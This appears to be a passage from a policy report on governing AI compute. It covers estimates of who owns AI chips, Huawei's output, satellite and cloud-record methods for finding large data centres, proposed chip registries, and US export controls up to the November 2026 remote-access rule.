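Ownership is also the easiest stage for a company with enough money to enter. Oracle began expanding its AI business aggressively around 2024. Its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025.

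The hyperscalers' share of AI chips may not keep growing. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from other customers. But Google and Amazon have kept nearly all of the chips they designed, which raises the hyperscalers' share.

### What the ownership estimates rest on

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many there are from companies' revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the AI computing revenue the company reports each quarter, divides it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price. To estimate who bought the chips, it uses Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. It splits that half among them using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and checks the result against what each buyer says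 it spent on equipment. For Google's TPUs, it uses the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips and orders them from TSMC.

Companies have occasionally published numbers that can be used to check the method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The model was much less accurate for Amazon. It first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million.

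These totals are approximate. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that range alone would put Google's share anywhere from about 21 to 27%. Its estimate of the world total also went from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 to about 20 million in later work covering 2025. The basic finding is still that a handful of American companies own most of the hardware. An error large enough to overturn it would be hard to reconcile with what those companies report to investors.

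The gaps in the data matter more to a regulator than the errors do:

- Chips that smugglers brought into China don't appear, and neither do chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024. That is a small part of the world total, but enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.
- Nearly a quarter of the total belongs to neither the five hyperscalers nor China. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, who include smaller cloud companies. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would presumably be somewhere in this group.
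- The data record who owns chips, not where they are. American companies often build data centres abroad, where another government's law applies.
- Vendors report a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server manufacturer. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running.
- Chip families that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, probably add less than 10%.

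The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues propose could fill most of these gaps, but it would not show where smuggled chips went after their last accurately reported sale.

### Why supply grows slowly

Hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, but Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that demand for AI output still appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

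Manufacturers can't increase supply quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, 蘇 reports, AI chips kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines full, and all kinds of memory were in short supply. Prices of Chinese AI chips rose by up to 50% within two months as memory became more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Relieving one shortage often exposes another, because a finished chip needs advanced silicon, HBM and a place on the packaging line. Even when all three are available, production takes time, and Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the silicon about ten weeks before the chip is sold.

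The hardware in Epoch AI's January total required more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell another 5.9 million chips in 2026. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment, those chips alone would need around 16 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on the growth of data centres.

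Scarcity makes compute easier to govern in some ways. A developer refused by the large suppliers can't simply buy elsewhere, and a supplier that loses a customer to an export ban can probably sell the same chips to another. But scarcity also makes any decision about who gets chips more contentious.

### Huawei's output and quality

China is the most likely place for an independent supply chain, and Huawei is its leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Memory is the main constraint, so Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each model:

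| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably from China's CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and only about a sixth use HBM made in China. Even a sixth looks optimistic, because Downing reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip will run largely on Korean memory, which US rules forbid the Korean companies to sell to China. Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design, with data connections twice as dense as those in the Korean products, according to TechNode's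 *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), but it would still need a company to manufacture it.

Huawei's move to domestic manufacturing also seems to have reduced the performance of each chip. At 8 bits, the Ascend 950 has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. The older 910C has nearly 0.8 of an H100's speed, if Epoch AI's assumption about its 8-bit performance is correct. Many 910Cs reportedly contain silicon from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei shrank each of the 950's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

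Huawei compensates for its chips' lower peak speed by linking more of them, with 384 in one of its systems against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 950DT may match the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B300 on work that depends mostly on memory speed, such as the later stage of inference, though Epoch had to guess the 950DT's price.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' earlier *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even assuming that it made 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026. It described the 2025 figure as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now also 800,000. Forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei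 could make, partly from foreign parts, but were roughly right about its computing power relative to Nvidia's.

A 4% share would leave China far behind in the number of experiments it could run and customers it could serve, but it wouldn't keep a Chinese developer below regulators' compute thresholds. If Huawei's 2026 output performed as its specifications suggest, a tenth of it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks at 30% utilisation.

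Whether Ascend chips can train frontier models in practice is less clear. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, with results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1. Training at that scale is therefore possible, even if Huawei's software uses each chip less efficiently than Nvidia's does. But half of Huawei's 2026 production is the 950PR, a chip it designed for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's prompt. Chinese developers may use domestic chips mostly for serving customers and save their Nvidia chips for training.

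### Did the controls speed China up?

Critics of US export controls argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Cambricon, also Chinese, got 79% of its 2024 revenue from a single customer, probably ByteDance. In 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. That year Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold, it gained four large new customers, and the average price of its main chip rose by about a quarter. Epoch AI thinks the H20 ban likely contributed to the demand.

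Defenders of the controls reply that China was building its own industry anyway. Cambricon was founded six years before the 2022 controls. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) links Huawei's resurgence to a national plan for self-reliance as well as to the controls, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also describes pressure from Beijing. Nvidia was preparing to export the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to China in early 2026, but shipments stalled while Beijing promoted domestic alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. This supports the defenders' argument, because relaxing American restrictions should have brought more Chinese buyers back to Nvidia if the restrictions alone had kept them away.

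Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different controls. Banning chip sales sends Chinese customers and their money to Huawei and Cambricon, while banning sales of lithography machines limits what those companies can do with the money. The Council on Foreign Relations credits American and allied equipment controls with holding SMIC at 7 nanometres. In 2026 the limits on production seem to matter more, because Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's orders. Extra demand therefore mostly raises prices and pays for future expansion.

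That expansion could eventually matter a great deal. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times Huawei's supply of usable HBM in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly, so with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggled HBM amounted to ten times the whole domestic supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11%. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's lower density. Its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one.

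Concentration in the most advanced chips therefore looks likely to last until about 2030, and longest in lithography. These are forecasts about an industry with very large state support, and the 800,000 figure shows that outside estimates of it can be wrong by a factor of two.

### Who gains power from concentration

Governments can use the chip industry's concentration as a lever only if they have authority over its companies. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, South Korea over Samsung and SK Hynix, and China over Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Micron, Nvidia, AMD and all five hyperscalers are American. The United States has by far the widest reach, since it also restricts what the Korean companies may sell to China. India or Brazil could regulate training on its own territory, but has no comparable way to influence who gets chips elsewhere.

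Concentration also strengthens the suppliers. TSMC kept 66.4% of its revenue after direct production costs in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*), an unusually high margin for a manufacturer. Industry sources said the company was becoming more open about using its bargaining power (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

TSMC makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so competition among designers does little to weaken its bargaining power. A government that asked TSMC to register every AI chip or turn away certain customers would be negotiating with a company that its own AI industry couldn't replace for years. The hyperscalers have similar bargaining power over cloud rules, and Google would be enforcing those rules partly against its own competitors.

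## Observational evidence: whether large computing sites can be found and measured

As Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, the ownership estimates described earlier don't show where AI chips are. They also don't show what the chips are running. A government that wanted to know more would have to look at the sites themselves.

Researchers using public sources can usually tell that a large site exists. They can estimate how many chips it holds to within a factor of two or so, but they learn almost nothing about what the chips are doing.

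### The signs of a large site

A cluster's chip count gives a rough estimate of how much power it needs. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the figure used earlier, 100,000 H100s draw about 128 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds about 14% for network switches and other computing equipment, which brings the total to 145 megawatts. Cooling and power conversion multiply that by about 1.2 at an efficient hyperscaler and 1.4 elsewhere, so the whole site needs 175 to 205 megawatts at its peak. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give a similar figure for the servers and network, about 150 megawatts.

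Nearly all the power a large computing site uses becomes heat, which must leave the building. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of diesel backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a warehouse can be just as big but has lorries and loading areas along its edges. These signs vary by country. Substations in China and the Gulf are often indoors, for instance, and some power plants are too far away to appear in the same image.

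Public documents also provide evidence of large sites. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Tax agreements, grid operators' announcements and contractors' publicity can reveal more. But permits describe plans, which change. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite pictures for a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits or company publications alone.

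### Two attempts to map the world's large sites

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, relied mainly on information that owners had made public. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted the names of systems from more than 20,000 websites, and the team checked about 2,500 candidates by hand. Around 500 qualified because they were each on a single campus and, when they opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time.

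The team estimates that its dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage depended heavily on how willing each owner was to publicize its systems. The dataset included about 43% of the H100s that Meta said it had, under 5% of Google's, 3% of the comparable chips at ByteDance, and none of Apple's or Tencent's.

China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the main public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless think they covered China about as well as the United States, because their Chinese total was 10 to 20% of a market research firm's estimate each year from 2020 to 2024. They had two Chinese-language analysts. They withheld the details of their search because Chinese websites had been redacted or replaced with malware after earlier reports cited them.

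In the dataset, the United States had about 75% of the capacity in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one in 16-bit performance. In H100-equivalents, which account for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that many Chinese chips lack, the American lead was nearly eight to one. Epoch AI's sales-based estimate gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate measures ownership rather than location, and at a later date, which may partly explain the difference. But the dataset misses more than four-fifths of the total, so its national shares may also be wrong.

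Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a more laborious method, used to build a database that began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch's analysts find candidates through news reports, rumours and older databases, then check them against satellite images and permits. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

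According to Epoch AI, the database covered 99 sites by late November 2026, with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

Sites missing from Epoch AI's database didn't necessarily escape detection. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and has only recently expanded outside the United States. Its *AI data centers* put coverage at 44% in September, while *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used an earlier figure of 15%. Much of the increase probably came from more effort. But most of the sites in the database belong to companies that announced them or didn't try to hide them. The database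 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large site, but weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

A more direct test used a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program identified every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. They attribute the drop to differences in cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 chips is fairly small but has the cooling towers of a much larger one. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

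### Hidden sites

Someone could hide a large computing site by building it underground, or by putting AI chips in an industrial site or general data centre that already has a reason to draw power. Either would add expense and slow the site's growth. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments also have ways of detecting underground construction. Teague and colleagues examined building on the seabed and concluded that only a rich state willing to accept large costs and delays could train a frontier model there, mainly because large clusters need constant manual repairs.

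Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide but that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would take 39 days. A cluster near the top of that range could therefore train a model that regulators care about, although one near the bottom is too slow to compete at today's frontier.

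Better algorithms make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the 10,000-chip cluster could match that 13-month run in about two weeks. Methods for training one model across distant sites could also let a developer keep each site small. The biggest sites, however, are becoming easier to see as they grow. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Satellites may therefore remain a good way to watch the leading developers long after they become likely to miss others who can build something dangerous.

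*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement for this reason. It would put more weight on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need no new technology. How well these sources would work depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal they are.

### Estimating the number of chips

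Epoch AI usually estimates a site's chip count from its cooling equipment. Its analysts measure the equipment using a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They use the result to work out how much power the computers can draw, then divide that by the power each chip needs.

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity are surprisingly accurate. On a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to 211.7 megawatts at the industry's standard rate of three gallons a minute per "cooling ton" and 4,396 watts per ton. Where Epoch AI had only a rougher figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, its results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

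Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of these comparisons, so the errors at a new site may be larger. It expects 80% of its estimates of computing power demand to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model made a worse error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it first gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external cooling even though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

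Several independent sources can narrow the range. Six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts for the total power demand of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Pilz and colleagues also checked their power estimates against figures that some owners had reported and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the estimates rise and fall with the reported figures, but it does not rule out a consistent error, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were a third too large.

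Estimating a site's chips from its power adds uncertainty, because the analysts often have to guess the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases. The following figures come from Epoch AI's site estimates, including *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last column divides computing capacity by power.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
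|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| VNET, Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

An analyst who measured power perfectly but confused the chips at Abilene with those at Horinger would misestimate computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6. A mistake that large is unlikely at a site with a known owner but more likely in China, where a site may hold Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips or smuggled ones.

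According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about power use or the number and type of chips. Epoch AI's later results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, but they were right about chip types, which analysts still have to infer from other records.

### What the chips are doing

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia shows how much outside observers can learn about a computing site. Epoch AI judged that one building was running because satellite images showed cars parked in front and coloured streaks on some of its cooling fans, a sign that the fans were moving. At another building, it saw water vapour above the cooling towers. It dated the completion of a third partly from a local government notice. It also found that one zone of the campus lacked the cooling capacity that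 AI chips need. This is more than Scher and Thiergart would expect, since they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

None of these clues shows whether a site is being used for training or inference. On paper, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at 30% utilisation, but the site would look much the same from above if the chips were being used to answer customers' questions instead.

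Even who uses a site is often uncertain. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips at Ulanqab, a larger Chinese site. American cloud companies also often keep secret which developer rents which site.

Electricity records would help a little. AI training draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters and chip factories. Ansari says that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling. Ansari also found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

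### Cloud companies' records

The company running the chips knows much more about their use than an outside observer does. A usage-reporting rule would require cloud companies to give a regulator some of their billing and technical records, such as which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and how the chips were connected. Customer checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, would add the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose.

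Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 94 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, so a warning at one-tenth of the threshold would come after about 9.4 million H100-hours. The cloud company would not need to read the customer's code or data.

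Such a warning would identify customers who could have trained a large model, along with many who had only run a popular one for users. Classifiers can help tell these apart. Ansari cites some that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and chip activity. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

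Customers can also divide a job among several cloud companies, none of which would see the total. Developers that own their chips, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2, have no separate cloud company to report on them. Google runs its own cloud, so it would be reporting on itself.

The United States briefly moved towards requiring these records. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for clusters that had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. It also called for American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the episode showed that cloud reporting is workable, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from an order that lasted less than fifteen months. Ansari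 also concedes that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate when customers tried to evade them.

Supporters still see customer checks as essential, especially for foreign users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without these checks or something similar, the US government can't know how China uses compute.

The drawback is that a regulator would hold a record of who was computing, how much and for what stated reason. A sudden rise in a small AI company's chip-hours could reveal that a new model was coming. Baker and colleagues would reduce the problem by limiting oversight to customers who use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt nearly everyone.

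### A registry of chips

The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues propose would track chips instead of customers, and it could also record their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten would start the record at the factory and continue it through testing, packaging and installation. If that worked, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before the registry began, because newer chips could not reach a hidden site without leaving a gap in the record.

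Existing chips are a serious problem, though. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers could trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips. Still, the total is roughly ten times the 100,000 H100s in the example above, and it grows every quarter that a registry is delayed.

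An international registry is still only a proposal, although most of the eight plans for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include one. Pilz and colleagues suggest the more modest step of having companies tell their own government the performance of their largest systems and how much infrastructure they have in total. A regulator would still need usage records, or chips that could report their own workloads, to learn what the chips were running.

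A registry would intrude less on cloud customers than identity checks, because it would not have to name them. The burden would fall mostly on the sites' owners. Pilz and colleagues note that companies often stay vague about the number and size of their systems to keep competitors guessing, and a complete list of locations would also be useful to a saboteur. These concerns matter less than they once did for the largest sites, because Epoch AI's public database already lists many of them. The registry would reveal more about smaller sites, which satellites tend to miss.

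## A policy in operation: US controls on AI chip exports

Registries and satellite images can show who has chips, but withholding chips is a separate problem. The United States has been trying to withhold advanced AI chips from China since October 2022. This policy is the largest test so far of whether compute is as excludable as Sastry and colleagues suggest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls through licences. A company must apply for one to send a listed item to a listed destination, and BIS can refuse. The requirement also covers many chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but because it uses American software and equipment, the "foreign direct product" rules bring the chips under US law.

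### Performance limits and the chips built to fit them

BIS issued the original rule on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 version covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, only just met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second.

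Nvidia could escape the rule by lowering either number, and it chose to lower the link speed. The A800 was an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut, and it kept the H100's full 16-bit speed. Slower links hamper anyone splitting a model across thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

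The 2023 revision dropped the test for links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added limits on "performance density", meaning TPP per square millimetre of silicon, to stop manufacturers from selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. It kept the licence requirement for all of China, as National Law Review (2023) noted.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the relevant limit of 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is just under another limit of 3.2. The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed, so it is poor for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and much of the time it takes to generate text is spent fetching weights from memory. When reasoning models made inference more important in late 2024 and early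 2025, the H20 became much more useful than one would expect from its TPP.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB per second) | Memory (TB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until late 2023 |
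| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

Manufacturers can design chips to fall just within a published limit. BIS could restrict each such chip only after it had appeared, which took about a year for the A800 and H800 and longer for the H20. The chips sold in the meantime stayed in China. A vaguer rule would have been harder to design around, but exporters would not have known what they were allowed to ship.

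The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the controls up the supply chain. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor. In January 2025, BIS began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

### A worldwide scheme that never ran

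Chips can reach China from any country that is free to buy them. BIS tried to address this in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, by requiring licences almost everywhere. The United States and 18 allies kept nearly free access, countries under an American arms embargo had almost none, and most of the world had national quotas. A typical quota was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

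Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, subject to some limits on where they put their computing power, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS told companies that chips sent to these authorised builders would not count against the host country's quota. Microsoft could therefore have expanded in India more easily than an Indian company, which helps explain why friendly governments disliked the scheme.

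The new administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most of it was due to apply, so we don't know whether its quotas would have reduced smuggling. The episode is better evidence of how hard such a broad control is to sustain politically. Because the rule covered every route to China, it also applied to nearly every customer, and too many of them objected.

### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

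In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that its H20 chip now needed an export licence because of the speed of its memory and its connections to other chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences after all, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the United States 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia did not receive large orders.

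In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications for such licences case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Within nine months the United States had gone from stopping sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to considering sales of one with nearly seven times that.

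The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. It also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

It is unclear how many chips have gone to China under this policy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) cites a report that US records show approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips. If those were all H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic performance, they would equal Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. But approved chips may not have been delivered, and H200 shipments stalled in early 2026 while Beijing promoted Chinese chips.

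Supporters of the sales wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Opponents thought the H200 would strengthen the developers that the policy was supposed to hold back. Both positions are coherent, but the government has acted on each in turn. This makes the results of either hard to assess and gives Chinese buyers a good reason not to rely on American supply.

### Why renting changed the problem

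A developer in Beijing can send data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the weights, without moving anything across the border that a customs officer could inspect.

This was legal for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. That was reasonable when companies mostly rented servers for websites and payrolls. But after 2023, a supplier needed a licence to send an advanced chip to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, while someone else could own the chip in Malaysia and rent it to the same company without one.

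Renting exposes a gap in the theoretical case for compute as a point of control. Export controls influence who holds a chip, and the holder can keep others from using it. But the holder can also rent it out, and can change customers every month. A border check happens once, whereas a rule against renting to particular customers has to apply for as long as the chip works. Regulators who want to exclude those customers have to control the chip's use, which requires knowing who the users are.

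The US government began to act after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping Chinese companies' legal remote rentals of Nvidia chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later suggested that a rule would help the department answer its critics. BIS (2026) published a remote access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

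### The rule of November 2026

According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and told the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The central provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates renting indirectly. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if the supplier knows that the chip will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The data centre can be anywhere. BIS will consider applications case by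 case.

A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. For the weakest chips that the main TPP limit covers, at 4,800 each, the equivalent is 2,500 chips (日本時事新聞, *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に*, 2026). For Google's TPUv7, worth about 2.3 H100s, it is roughly 330.

This is a low threshold. At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, or hold ten copies of Kimi K3 in memory at two bytes per weight. The rule therefore covers useful work well below the frontier, including serving customers. That many chips also draw only about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which data centres were reliably recognisable in the satellite study described earlier, so BIS will have to depend on the operators'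 own records.

Several provisions follow the chip after its first sale:

- If a data centre starts supplying such companies later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies to anyone who possesses the chip.
- Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre for the threshold.
- An intermediary doesn't remove the obligation. 日本時事新聞 explains that a customer from another country also counts if the operator knows that it is training a model for a Chinese company.
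- Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so it limits suppliers and doesn't set a total for any one Chinese developer.

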